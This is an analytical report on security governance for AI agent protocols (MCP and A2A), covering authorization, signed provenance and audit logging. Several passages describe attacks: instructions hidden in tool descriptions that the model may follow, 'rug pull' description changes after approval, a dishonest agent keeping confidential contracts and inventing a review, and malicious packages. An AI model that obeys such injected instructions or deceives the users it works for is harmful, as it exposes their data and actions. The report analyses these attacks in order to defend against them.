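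To produce these findings, the researchers had a language model turn the specification into 929 separate statements, from which they built a map of 37 states that an A2A exchange can be in. The model then searched the map for gaps, but people still had to check its results. Of 16 weaknesses that passed the automated checks, the researchers rejected four because existing rules already prevented them, and one was a duplicate. One full run cost about $41 in model fees, and checking a finding by hand took about 15 minutes or less, so A2A's maintainers could practically do this before every release. Their steering committee has responded to the report and is working with Lotfi and colleagues on changes.

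### Does the case for optional authorization hold up?

The two main reasons for leaving authorization optional are that some servers run locally and some serve public data. Local servers don't justify making it optional for remote ones, because the specification already treats the two separately and a MUST for remote servers wouldn't affect local ones. Both scans looked only at remote servers, so the local-server reason doesn't apply to any of the open servers they found.

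Public data is a better reason to keep authorization optional. A developer who puts up a weather server for a weekend shouldn't have to run a login system for it. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations that didn't seem to hold anything sensitive. Servers also disappeared quickly in Padilla's scans, which fits this finding.

Because authorization is OPTIONAL, the weather server and the exposed customer database both conform, even though one developer decided against authorization and the other forgot it. A client can't tell the difference. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions suggested that anyone could run commands on the machine without logging in. Some of those machines may have been disposable sandboxes, but tools that run commands do more than serve public data.

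We don't know what share of open servers are harmless. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many open servers they examined or what share were demonstrations, and Padilla counted command-running tools, not the servers that offered them. If nearly all open servers are harmless, an unconditional MUST would mainly burden people who don't need authorization, but the present rule is hard to defend if a fifth of them can change or delete private data. A scan that sorted open servers by what their tools can do would be more useful to the maintainers than another count of missing logins.

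A rule could also stop short of OAuth and require only some credential, at minimum a static key, for any remote server that can read private data or change anything. That would have kept people without a credential out of the customer database. It wouldn't provide scopes, since an ordinary key often gives access to everything, and developers would have to judge whether their data is private. But a developer who has to decide that is less likely to forget authorization altogether.

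Padilla recommends turning OAuth on by default in the SDKs, much as Kubernetes' installers did with role-based access control. Padilla says the easiest way to create a remote MCP server currently produces an open one. With OAuth on by default, some developers would still copy the line that turns it off from a tutorial, which would be the right choice for a weather server. But anyone who left a customer database open would at least have had to turn OAuth off on purpose.

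Neither reason applies strongly to A2A, because its agents usually run remotely and often take on work that involves somebody's data or permissions. An agent that only gives out train times may not need to know who is asking. The MUST that Lotfi and colleagues propose would not affect such an agent, because it applies only when an agent asks for further permission.

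## Provenance: OpenSSF standards and signed agent descriptions

A server that checks scopes correctly can still be a fake. The token specifies what the employee may do, but the client can't use it to find out who wrote the server. Many MCP servers are distributed as packages through npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python code. Both registries have been trying for years to get publishers to sign their uploads, so their experience is a good guide to what would happen if publishers were asked for signatures under MCP or A2A.

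### From a file to a signed attestation

When the programmer Simon Willison uploaded a test version of the Python tool llm in November 2024, PyPI displayed an attestation beside it. The attestation gave the file's name, a digest beginning "dde98995", and the publisher, a workflow called publish.yml in Willison's GitHub repository. The workflow is a script that GitHub runs to build and release the software. The digest is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so changing a single character would produce a different one.

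PyPI's attestations rely on Sigstore, a free signing service hosted by OpenSSF, the foundation whose badge CNCF projects need to graduate. Sigstore uses an existing login, so maintainers don't have to guard a secret key for years as they did with older methods. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) outlines the process. GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived token that identifies it. The signing software creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to a certificate authority called Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the workflow for a few minutes. The software signs the file's name and digest with the private key, then deletes that key. A public log called Rekor records the signing. Because nobody can change old entries without being detected, maintainers can watch the log for signatures they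 never made.

To verify the file, a user's software recomputes the digest and compares it with the signed one. It checks that the signature fits the certificate, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the log holds the entry. It also has to check that the signing workflow is the one it expected, publish.yml in Willison's repository. Without this last check, the signature proves only that somebody signed the file, because anyone can get a valid certificate for a workflow in their own repository.

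*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that most package signatures identify the builder but not the registry that distributed the file. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a package under the same name as a company's private package. If the company's software downloads the public package by mistake, the signature may still be valid.

An attestation also doesn't give an outsider enough information to confirm that a file matches its source code. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries and compared the results with the published files. Among unsigned packages whose rebuild finished, the share that matched, ignoring differences such as timestamps, ranged from 53% on npm to 87% on crates.io, the Rust registry. Signed packages did better, but mostly because projects that sign also tend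 to have orderly builds. When the researchers rebuilt the same signed packages with and without the recorded provenance, the record raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points. Some records were also misleading, because they named the source version that started the workflow even though the workflow then edited the source before publishing.

### SLSA's missing fourth level

OpenSSF's main standard for provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how well a producer protects software from tampering on its way to users. It is voluntary. The first version, 0.1, came out in 2021 with four levels. SLSA's *Security levels* called the fourth "the ideal end state". That level required that a second person review every change and that the build be hermetic, meaning it can't use any input that it doesn't list. Version 1.0, finalized on 19 April 2023,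 included neither requirement.

| | Version 0.1 (2021) | Version 1.0 (April 2023) | Version 1.2 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Levels 1 to 4 | Build Levels 1 to 3 | Build Levels 1 to 3 and Source Levels 1 to 4 |
| Signed provenance from a hosted build service | Level 2 | Build Level 2 | Build Level 2 |
| Review by a second person | Level 4 | Not included | Source Level 4 |
| Hermetic build | Level 4 | Not included | Not included |
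| Guidance on checking provenance | None | Included | Included |

SLSA describes version 1.0 as "more stable and better defined than v0.1, but less ambitious". The maintainers expected to have to rewrite the top level and the source requirements, and preferred to "release a small but stable base now". They also wanted to make adoption easier. On the single scale, a company that secured its builds got no credit until it had also met the source requirements, which the maintainers thought "made adoption cumbersome".

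There is good evidence that the maintainers meant to restore what they had removed. Version 0.1 was an alpha release, and SLSA had warned that its third and fourth levels were the most likely to change. In 2023 the maintainers said they planned both a source track and a fourth build level. SLSA (2025) added the source track in version 1.2, with review by a second person as its top level, two years and seven months after version 1.0 had left that review out. Version 1.0 also filled a serious gap by explaining how to check provenance. The earlier text had explained only how to produce it, although most of the attacks that SLSA addresses succeed if nobody checks.

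The maintainers phased in one half of the old Level 4 but have not restored the other, the hermetic build requirement. SLSA still lists it under "Future directions", among requirements that "may or may not be part of a future Build L4". After more than three and a half years, it is fair to call it dropped, at least for now.

The review requirement, the half that returned, is also easier to avoid. Version 0.1 required a second reviewer for the top level, but a producer can now advertise Build Level 3, the highest build level, even if nobody has reviewed the code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, but its list of values for the machine-readable certificate stops at the third, so software that follows the list can't report that a project has reached the fourth. The omission is probably an oversight.

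A May 2026 attack on TanStack, which publishes widely used JavaScript libraries, showed what the build levels are for. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker planted malicious code in a cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds, and TanStack's release workflow loaded it. The code then copied the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages, all with valid attestations that named the correct repository and workflow. SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that the valid provenance did not protect users.

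Build Level 3 requires a build service to stop one run from influencing another and to keep signing secrets away from the steps that a project controls. A service that met those requirements as written should have blocked this attack. But npm accepts packages from services that don't meet them, and from maintainers who build on their own laptops. SLSA lets each registry or company decide what happens when a check fails, so a level is binding only where one of them refuses software that falls short.

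### Many signers, few checkers

PyPI got publishers to sign by making signing the default. It already offered trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a named workflow, so the project no longer needs a long-lived password that could be stolen. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the signing feature, calls enablement by default "a key design constraint". Projects that used trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool began to sign as soon as they updated the tool.

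Soon after the launch, Sigstore reported that just over 5% of PyPI's 360 most popular projects were publishing attestations. In its review of the following year, PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of all uploads included attestations and just over 20% used trusted publishing. Most uploads that could easily be signed therefore were, as we would expect from a secure default.

In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub, which owns npm, says it had meant to let trusted publishing spread "organically" until a run of attacks made that look too slow. It then strongly encouraged projects to switch but did not require them to.

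Estimates of how many packages are signed vary widely. In May 2026, Solarin and colleagues found provenance on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found it on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of a random sample. The estimates differ mainly because Santos-Grueiro counted only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes the many abandoned packages that will never be signed. The higher figure is more relevant for a developer who mostly installs popular, maintained software.

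Far fewer people check the signatures. In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added a setting that refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. For example, it would block an unsigned version of a package that used to be signed. The setting is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, a tiny share of the millions of JavaScript projects there. Of those repositories, 37% exempted some releases.

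The exemptions are easy to understand, because the setting can block legitimate security fixes. With it on, pnpm could not install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from one release of semver, a library with about a billion downloads a week. A maintainer had fixed a security flaw in semver's current version, then manually published the same fix for people on an older version. That release, 6.3.1, lacked the provenance that the current version had, so pnpm refused it as a "possible package takeover".

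The setting also missed many attacks. It can't detect missing evidence in a package that never had any, and only 17.5% of 1,654 hijacked packages had provenance or a trusted publisher beforehand. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The setting would have flagged 17 of these releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 through by adding evidence, in most cases provenance from a repository of their own. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 without checking signatures, but this works only if somebody else finds the malware first.

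A stronger check would verify who signed a release as well as whether anyone did. A rule that compared the signer's full identity across releases raised an alert on 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases. The certificate includes the branch or version tag, which often changes with each release. Leaving out the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%. That rate would be more manageable for users, but someone would still have to investigate each alert.

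Santos-Grueiro suggests letting each project give the registry a list of workflows that may publish its packages, so that the registry can reject uploads from any other source. This seems the most promising of the options, because millions of users would no longer have to turn on a check and interpret its warnings. It would not have stopped the TanStack attack, which used the project's own workflow. It would also force maintainers to publish every fix through a listed workflow or declare an exception, which an attacker could use too.

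### Signed models

OpenSSF extended signing to AI models in June 2025 with its model-signing specification. A model can consist of dozens of files. The signer lists the digest of each file and signs the list, so a user can detect if someone has replaced, removed or added a file. The signature is stored in a separate file, and the signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or a plain key.

NVIDIA, which helped develop the specification, has signed the models it publishes in its catalog since March 2025. It could start without waiting for anyone else because it controls both the models and the catalog, but its customers still have to verify the signatures. Google has worked on signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data.

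A valid signature shows that these are the files NVIDIA released, but not what data went into training or whether the model behaves well. Many agents call a model over the internet, and the companies using them can't check a signature because they never receive the files.

### Agent Cards

Each A2A agent publishes a description of itself, called an Agent Card, that includes its name, address and skills. Lotfi and colleagues call the card the only basis for trust in everything that follows, since A2A deliberately hides how an agent does its work. The specification says an agent MAY sign its card. If it does, it MUST first put the card into a standard form so that the same content always produces the same digest. This is another conditional requirement, and a client that accepts unsigned cards does not violate the specification.

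A2A's maintainers have a reasonable defense for leaving signing optional. When a client fetches a card from the company's own website, HTTPS already confirms which domain it came from, so a signature adds little. A signature matters more when the client finds the card in someone else's directory, where the operator or an intruder could have changed the address the client will send its tasks to. The rule could therefore keep signing optional on an agent's own site but require it for any card that a directory passes on.

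Signing would not stop the attack that worries Lotfi and colleagues. A dishonest agent could advertise that it reviews contracts, sign its card, receive a company's confidential contracts, keep copies and send back an invented review. Every message would follow the protocol, so nothing would produce an error. To prevent this, someone other than the agent would have to test the claimed skill and sign the result, and A2A has no field for that signed result.

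### Who published an MCP server

MCP had no rule on signing tool descriptions when Zheng and Zhang examined it, but its official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, sets some conditions for listing a server. The registry is only a directory, and the code is held on npm, PyPI and other sites. To list a server under a name beginning "io.github.alice", a publisher has to log in to GitHub as alice. For a name beginning "com.example", the publisher has to prove control of example.com. If the server is an npm or PyPI package, the package must also contain the server's registry name, so that a stranger can't list it as their own.

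These rules work because the registry can reject a publisher. They establish who controls a name, so a bank could accept only servers listed under its suppliers' domains. But the registry doesn't require an attestation, so the rules can't establish what source code a server came from. Using the registry is also optional, since a client can connect to any server whose address the user supplies.

That same month, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. Its first fifteen versions had been harmless. Postmark had nothing to do with the package, so users who accepted only servers with names verified under Postmark's own domain would have avoided it. An attestation alone would not have helped, because the developer who added the malicious line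 could have signed that version too.

Attestations are harder to use for remote servers because an attestation describes a file, and the user of a remote server never receives the program. The server's owner can also replace the program at any time. The client receives only the server's replies, including the descriptions of its tools.

Those descriptions can be dangerous because the language model reads them and may follow instructions hidden inside. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described a "rug pull", in which a server offers a harmless tool, waits for the user to approve it and then changes the description. MCP's November 2025 text offered little protection. Under it, a server that had declared it would announce changes to its list of tools SHOULD do so, but a dishonest server would not announce them. Clients were not required to compare a new description with the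 approved one or to ask the user again.

A client could close this gap without the server's help. It would store a digest of each tool's description when the user approves the tool, and check that the description still matches before every later use. This is about as much work as the login server check that MCP made compulsory in July 2026, and it also protects the client's own users, so under the model of adoption it should be among the easiest provenance rules to pass. The main objection is the one pnpm ran into. Honest developers often rewrite descriptions, and users who see too many warnings stop reading them. A client could reduce the number of warnings by asking for approval again only for tools that can change or delete data. The check would still have missed postmark-mcp, where the malicious change was in the code.

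### Content Credentials and stripped signatures

Content Credentials is a similar standard for photographs and videos, and it has a weakness that agent protocols could easily share. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file, including whether AI was involved. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition in 2021 under the Joint Development Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. A steering committee of member companies runs it, and Google, OpenAI and Meta have since joined.

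C2PA started a conformance program in 2025. A product has to pass before its maker can get a signing certificate recognized under C2PA's official list. This gives C2PA some power over companies that sign pictures, but none over the websites that receive them. Many sites compress uploads to save space and discard the signed record along with other hidden data. The picture then looks like one that was never signed, and viewers get no warning.

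In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not, although Meta sits on the steering committee. As with Do Not Track, the senders had attached the signal, but the receivers had little reason to act on it unless a law required them to.

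C2PA's technical answer is a watermark, hidden in the picture, that points to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. The watermark can survive compression, but someone has to look for it, and heavy editing may destroy it.

Packages mostly avoid this problem because npm and PyPI store the attestation themselves and supply it with the file. Agent Cards in third-party directories and MCP tool lists that pass through a company's gateway are more like the pictures, because the intermediary can drop the signature and forward the rest. A client can't detect that a signature was removed unless it has information from another source that the publisher always signs. The MCP registry could provide that information, since it already verifies publishers' names.

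## Audit logs

If an agent uses a signed tool to delete the wrong files, the signature can show who published the tool, but somebody still has to work out what happened. The server's ordinary log may be little help, because developers write those logs to find faults and can shorten or delete entries as they like.

An audit log must be credible to people who don't trust whoever keeps it. It must be complete, so that a missing entry means nothing happened. It must identify the person and the program behind each action. It must also preserve the order of events, since a deletion at 10:42 may be unauthorized if the employee lost access at 10:41. Nobody, including the server's administrator, should be able to change an entry undetected, and someone outside the team that runs the server must be able to read the log. Of these requirements, the audit principle in Zheng and Zhang's *AgentRFC* covers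 only completeness, which it checks only by counting entries.

### A record of the deletion

The table shows what a good log entry for the three-file deletion might contain and where a server using the July 2026 version of MCP would get each item. The values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Does an MCP message supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | No; the server has to count |
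| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | No; the server uses its own clock |
| Person | Employee 7731 | No; the access token may identify the employee, if the server requires one |
| Agent | drive-assistant 2.1 | Usually; the client SHOULD give its name, but can give any name |
| Tool | delete_files | Yes |
| Files | draft1.doc, draft2.doc, old-budget.xls | Yes, if the tool takes file names |
| Scope | files:write | No; it belongs to the token |
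| Approval | "Delete 3 files?" answered yes | Only if the server asked the question through MCP |
| Result | Three files deleted | Yes, in the server's reply |
| Link to related steps | Trace 4bf92f35… | Only if the client sends it |
| Reason | Employee asked for old drafts to be cleared | No |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | 9c1e07… | No |

MCP messages record what happened fairly well, but they are a poor record of who was responsible. A server that doesn't use authorization may be able to log only that a program calling itself "drive-assistant" deleted three files. The reason for the deletion is missing because it is in the conversation between the employee and the assistant, which the server never receives and perhaps shouldn't.

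Each request also has an ID, but counting IDs isn't a reliable way to count deletions. According to Model Context Protocol, if the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new ID. The log may then show two deletions when the employee asked for one.

The July version made one part of the record easier to collect. Clients that connect over HTTP must now put the tool's name in a header, and servers must reject a request if the header doesn't match the message. A company can therefore route its agents' traffic through a gateway that logs every tool call without reading the message. The gateway would still have to read the message to record the three file names.

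### What MCP deprecated in July 2026

The same version deprecated Logging soon after the open project joined a foundation. Logging was a channel for diagnostic messages, not a safety feature. For example, a server could report to the client that its database connection had failed and mark the message as an error or a notice. Servers chose what to report, and clients did not have to keep the messages.

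It could not have carried the sample record anyway, because the record names the employee and Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) forbids personal identifying information in these messages.

Van Gent (2026), a Core Maintainer, proposed the change on 14 April in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. Van Gent argued that established tools already did the job better and that Logging gave every client and server more to implement for little value. The proposal describes Logging's security implications as "minimal". It recommends that local servers write to stderr, the stream programs normally use for error messages, and that others use OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for monitoring software.

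Van Gent's proposal changed no messages, and under MCP's twelve-month rule and current release schedule, Logging will keep working until at least September 2027. A separate proposal took effect immediately. It removed the command that clients used to set the level of log detail for a whole connection, and a server now MUST NOT send log messages unless the client asks for them in that request.

MCP had no audit requirement for Van Gent's proposal to remove. The November 2025 text on tools said only that clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, and the proposal left that recommendation unchanged.

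Deprecating Logging was still a small loss, because it gave customers a standard way to receive messages from a server run by another company. With OpenTelemetry, the server's operator usually collects the data, and customers have to negotiate to see it. Park (2026) explains in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, on the AAIF's blog, that the deprecation does not mean "stop logging", and advises operators of remote servers to keep audit logs. The advice is sound, but operators don't have to follow it.

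In March 2026, the roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) listed audit trails first among the problems enterprises were running into. The maintainers expected most of the solutions to be extensions, so as not to make the base protocol "heavier for everyone else". Five months later, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that most of the enterprise work had arrived as authorization improvements. The roadmap of 16 November still has no audit-trail item.

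A proposed framework for "interceptors" could eventually help. According to the login company WorkOS, it was filed in November 2025 and would affect both what an agent may do and what evidence remains afterwards. The framework has its own working group and is still a draft, though some developers are already building on the idea.

### Traces are not audit logs

The July 2026 version also standardized the names of three fields that help connect records from different programs. The fields come from two W3C formats, Trace Context and Baggage. The main field, "traceparent", contains a long random number that identifies the whole operation and a shorter one that identifies the step that made the current call. If the assistant calls the file server and the file server calls a storage service, all three can record the same long number, which lets an investigator put the steps together. The other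 two fields, "tracestate" and "baggage", carry extra data for monitoring products and applications.

The Model Context Protocol proposal explains that several SDKs were already sending these fields, and that others might choose different names and break the chain. Sending them is still optional. They matter more now that MCP has dropped sessions, because successive requests from one assistant can reach different machines, and no single server necessarily receives them all.

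But people usually run traces to find slow or failing requests, and OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* advises that "you do not need 100% of your traces" if most requests succeed quickly. A company that keeps a random 1% of its traces has a 99% chance of discarding the one that shows the three deleted files. An audit system has to keep every entry, even if that means storing some of them twice.

OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI agents is also unfinished. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so names can still change. The project moved this work into a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* preserves an older list with four MCP fields: the method, the protocol version, the address of a resource and a session ID, though MCP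 no longer has sessions. None of these fields identifies the user, but a developer could use OpenTelemetry's general fields for that.

apeirora's *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry* tests how log messages travel through several systems, as part of an effort to make OpenTelemetry "fit for audit logging purposes". Telling MCP developers to use OpenTelemetry for monitoring is reasonable, but the toolkit still needs this work for auditing.

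### The NSA's guidance

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026) is the US National Security Agency's advice to organizations that use the protocol. The agency released it on 20 May, a day before MCP's maintainers locked the July version, so it describes the earlier rules.

On access control, the NSA objects that MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity. Many implementations have no authentication, and those that have it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. The NSA also considers optional authorization risky even for harmless servers. A developer may put up a weather server without restrictions, and someone may later adapt it to handle users' locations or other sensitive data.

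One criticism of approvals is that they don't last. Many products ask the user before connecting to an account or taking an action, but some have no way to record the answer. Even an approved server can often gain new abilities or access to more data without further approval, as in a rug pull. A log entry with only the word "approved" would then be misleading, so an audit log should also record the tool's description at the time of approval.

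The NSA found the rules on tokens similarly incomplete. MCP recommends that tokens expire but leaves implementers to decide much of how they are renewed and canceled. An attacker with a stolen token could impersonate a legitimate client, and the log would attribute the attacker's actions to that client.

The NSA reports, without giving a count, that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, because MCP leaves implementers to decide what an audit requires. It wants logs to show the sequence of actions across sessions, include the source of each request where possible, and help detect repeated requests and failed authorization.

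The recommendations go well beyond logging:

- Record every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Feed these records into the organization's existing security monitoring.
- Sign sensitive messages, and give them an expiry time and protection against replay, so that an attacker can't capture a deletion request and send it again.
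- Check parameters before running a tool, confine the tool in a sandbox, and treat its output as untrusted before passing it to the next one.
- Separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, prefer local servers for private data, and filter outgoing connections.
- Choose maintained software, keep an inventory of it, install security fixes, and scan the network for MCP servers that nobody approved.

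The organizations that deploy MCP are responsible for nearly all of this. The guidance calls for clearer specifications but mostly explains how to manage without them. A large bank can follow it, but a small company that rents an assistant and connects it to five outside servers can't make those servers keep logs, and may not find out if they don't.

### Kubernetes: a full record, if someone asks for it

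Kubernetes, an open project, supports detailed audit logs but does not require them. Its API server can record who sent each request, when, from which address, what it concerned and whether it succeeded. An administrator writes an audit policy, a list of rules that sets how much to record for each kind of request, from nothing to basic details to the full request and response. If the administrator supplies no policy, the API server records no audit events.

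Kubernetes audit logging has been stable since version 1.12, in 2018, so immaturity doesn't explain why it is off by default. Logging uses memory and disk space, and a sensible policy depends on what the cluster does. The Kubernetes example policy records only basic details of requests involving secrets, since a full record would put passwords in the log.

Kubernetes also lets administrators decide what happens when logging fails. In one mode, the API server keeps handling requests and may lose log entries. In the strictest mode, it refuses a request if it can't first record that the request arrived. This is very close to making a log mandatory to use, but a full disk can then stop the whole cluster, much as PodSecurityPolicy stopped programs that had no policy.

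Google's hosted Kubernetes always records administrative changes, while Amazon's leaves audit logs off until the customer turns them on. Both can be certified because the Kubernetes conformance tests don't cover audit logs. An MCP hosting platform could likewise keep a basic log for every server it runs, even if the specification doesn't require one.

### Certificate Transparency

A second precedent did become compulsory, though the standards body did not require it. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, created hundreds of false ones, including one for Google. Browsers accepted them, and people in Iran had their email intercepted. Domain owners had no general way to learn that someone had issued a certificate in their name.

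Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, proposed public logs of all certificates. The IETF published their design, Certificate Transparency, as an Experimental RFC (RFC 6962) in June 2013. An issuer sends each certificate to a log and gets back a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. The website sends browsers this promise along with the certificate. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

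The log has to prove that it adds entries without altering old ones. The sample record does this with a chain, in which each entry holds a fingerprint of the one before, but a checker then has to go through all the entries in between. Certificate Transparency uses a tree, which is much faster. Suppose a log has four entries, E1 to E4, and H is a function that computes a fingerprint. The log first computes one for each entry, then combines them in pairs:

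h1 = H(E1), h2 = H(E2), h3 = H(E3), h4 = H(E4)

h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The log signs the root. (The real design also marks entries and pairs differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

If E3 is the employee's deletion, the operator can prove that it is in the log by supplying only h4 and h12. The checker computes h3 from a copy of the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. For a log of a million entries, the operator would supply about 20 fingerprints.

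A checker can use the same method to confirm that nobody has changed earlier entries. When the log had only two entries, its root was h12. A checker who saved that value can ask for h34 and compute the new root from the two. If someone had since changed E1, the result would not match the root of the altered tree. An operator could still show one tree to the employee and another to the auditor, so people have to compare the roots they receive.

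None of this forces issuers to log certificates. Chrome introduced that requirement in stages. From 2015, it gave the most expensive kind of certificate a special display of the company's name only if the certificate was logged. In 2016, it required logging for all new certificates from Symantec, which had issued some without the domain owners' permission. It extended the rule to every public issuer for certificates dated after 30 April 2018, six months later than first planned. Apple followed in October 2018 and Firefox in 2025. The IETF's second version of the standard, published in 2021, is also labeled experimental.

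Certificate Transparency succeeded because customers would notice immediately if a certificate issuer didn't log their certificates. An MCP client could similarly require a signed receipt for each deletion. The Internet-Draft *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) describes a format for such receipts. Each receipt records who made the access decision, the tool, the outcome and the time, and anyone can check it without contacting the receipt's issuer. Any individual can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not yet endorsed this one.

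But a browser can reject a certificate before sending anything, whereas a receipt for a deletion arrives after the files are gone. By then, the client can only stop using that server. It would be better for the server to log the request, return the receipt and wait for the client to confirm before deleting anything. This would fit with how MCP servers already send questions such as "Delete 3 files?" Even then, the client would hold receipts only for its own requests. A server that deleted files for someone else could leave no record, and nothing would prompt the employee's client to look for one.

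*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) suggests using hardware to narrow this gap. A gateway runs in a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. It checks each tool call against a written policy and signs a record of the decision. An outsider can verify which program and policy produced the record, but has to trust the chip maker. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. The software is a developer preview. It covers only what passes through the gateway, so it can't yet prove what the file server did with the request.

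### Privacy, cost and secrecy

A complete log shows which files each employee opened and what they asked an assistant to do, so a manager or a thief could misuse it. The NSA recommends recording exact parameters but doesn't set a limit on how long to keep them.

A company can keep the details private and give outsiders only fingerprints, which are all they need to check the tree. But plain fingerprints protect guessable information poorly. Someone who suspects that an employee deleted "layoffs-2027.xls" can compute the fingerprint of an entry with that name and see whether it matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before computing its fingerprint and keeping that value private.

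This also makes limited retention possible. After, say, a year, the company deletes the entry and its random value but keeps the fingerprint. The tree can still be verified, and nobody can learn anything useful from the fingerprint. But nobody can then investigate a deletion discovered in the thirteenth month, so a fixed retention period in the protocol would suit some users badly. A specification could instead require operators to publish their own period.

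Storage is a minor part of the cost. If each record takes one kilobyte, a busy server with ten million calls a day produces about 10 gigabytes daily, or 900 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on an ordinary disk. It costs more to restrict access to the records, search them and pay someone to read them. As with authorization, a rule could exempt the weather server, and the SDKs could write the basic record automatically.

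Commercial secrecy is harder to dismiss, because the tool's operator and its customer may each want to hide something from the other. Companies complained that Certificate Transparency's public logs revealed the names of internal servers and unannounced products. Drafts of its second version included ways to hide part of a name, but the published standard left them out. Companies that want secrecy can use a certificate that covers a whole domain, or one from a private issuer whose certificates browsers don't require to be logged.

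Agent logs can stay private. The employee's company can keep the full request and the reply, while the server's operator keeps its internal steps and gives the company a signed fingerprint of them. If the two later disagree about the deletion, the operator can show the original entry to an arbitrator, who checks it against the fingerprint. An operator with something to hide might refuse, and then the fingerprint proves only that a record once existed. The company would need a contract or a law to obtain the entry. The EU's AI Act already requires some high-risk systems to keep logs.

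## Enforcement from outside: dominant clients, buyers and law

The AI Act's logging duty is already law, but nobody has to comply with it before December 2027. The companies that make AI assistants have moved faster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each publish a directory of MCP servers, and a developer who wants to be listed has to accept rules that the specification leaves out or makes optional.

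### What the directories demand

MCP's tool labels are optional, and the proposals to extend them stalled. But Anthropic requires every server in Claude's directory to supply all the labels that apply to its tools. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing labels. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers to state explicitly whether each tool only reads data, whether it can take destructive actions, and whether it reaches the open internet or other open-ended destinations.

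In Claude, tools labeled read-only can run without asking the user each time, while those labeled destructive always prompt. Anthropic also rejects any tool that can both read and write, so the shared drive's developer would have to offer separate tools for listing and deleting files. The employee would then get a prompt before the tool deleted the three files.

A dishonest developer can still mislabel a tool, as MCP's maintainers objected, but there are now checks of varying depth. Anthropic scans each new server automatically and by default lists it under a "Community" label. Reviewers try out each tool only if Anthropic selects the server for the "Verified" label.

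| | MCP specification | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | Microsoft's certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Optional | OAuth 2.0 for remote servers that need a login | Developer's choice, but permissions must be visible and minimal | Required; OAuth preferred, keys and passwords accepted |
| Tool labels | Optional | Required | Three required | Required only in a separate Copilot gallery |
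| Publisher | No identity check | Must control the domains the server uses | Verified person or business | Verified business |
| Audit log | Clients SHOULD log tool use | No requirement | No requirement | Enough data to support auditing |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's authentication rules are conditional, like MCP's own, so a server that requires no login can still be listed. If a developer forgets to add authorization, the server may be listed anyway unless a reviewer notices. Microsoft was stricter in February 2026, when its certification required every server to support some form of authentication. Microsoft was also the only one of the three to ask for audit data, though it didn't specify what the records should contain.

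Microsoft's other program, for its Copilot gallery, avoids the problem of deletion by allowing only tools that search or fetch. Microsoft also requires the server's developer to sign a legal agreement, and each customer's administrator has to approve the server.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describe a defense against the rug pull. OpenAI periodically compares each server's tool descriptions with the published ones. If a developer changes a description, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes automated checks. Like the digest check that any MCP client could run itself, this comparison would miss a change in the server's code.

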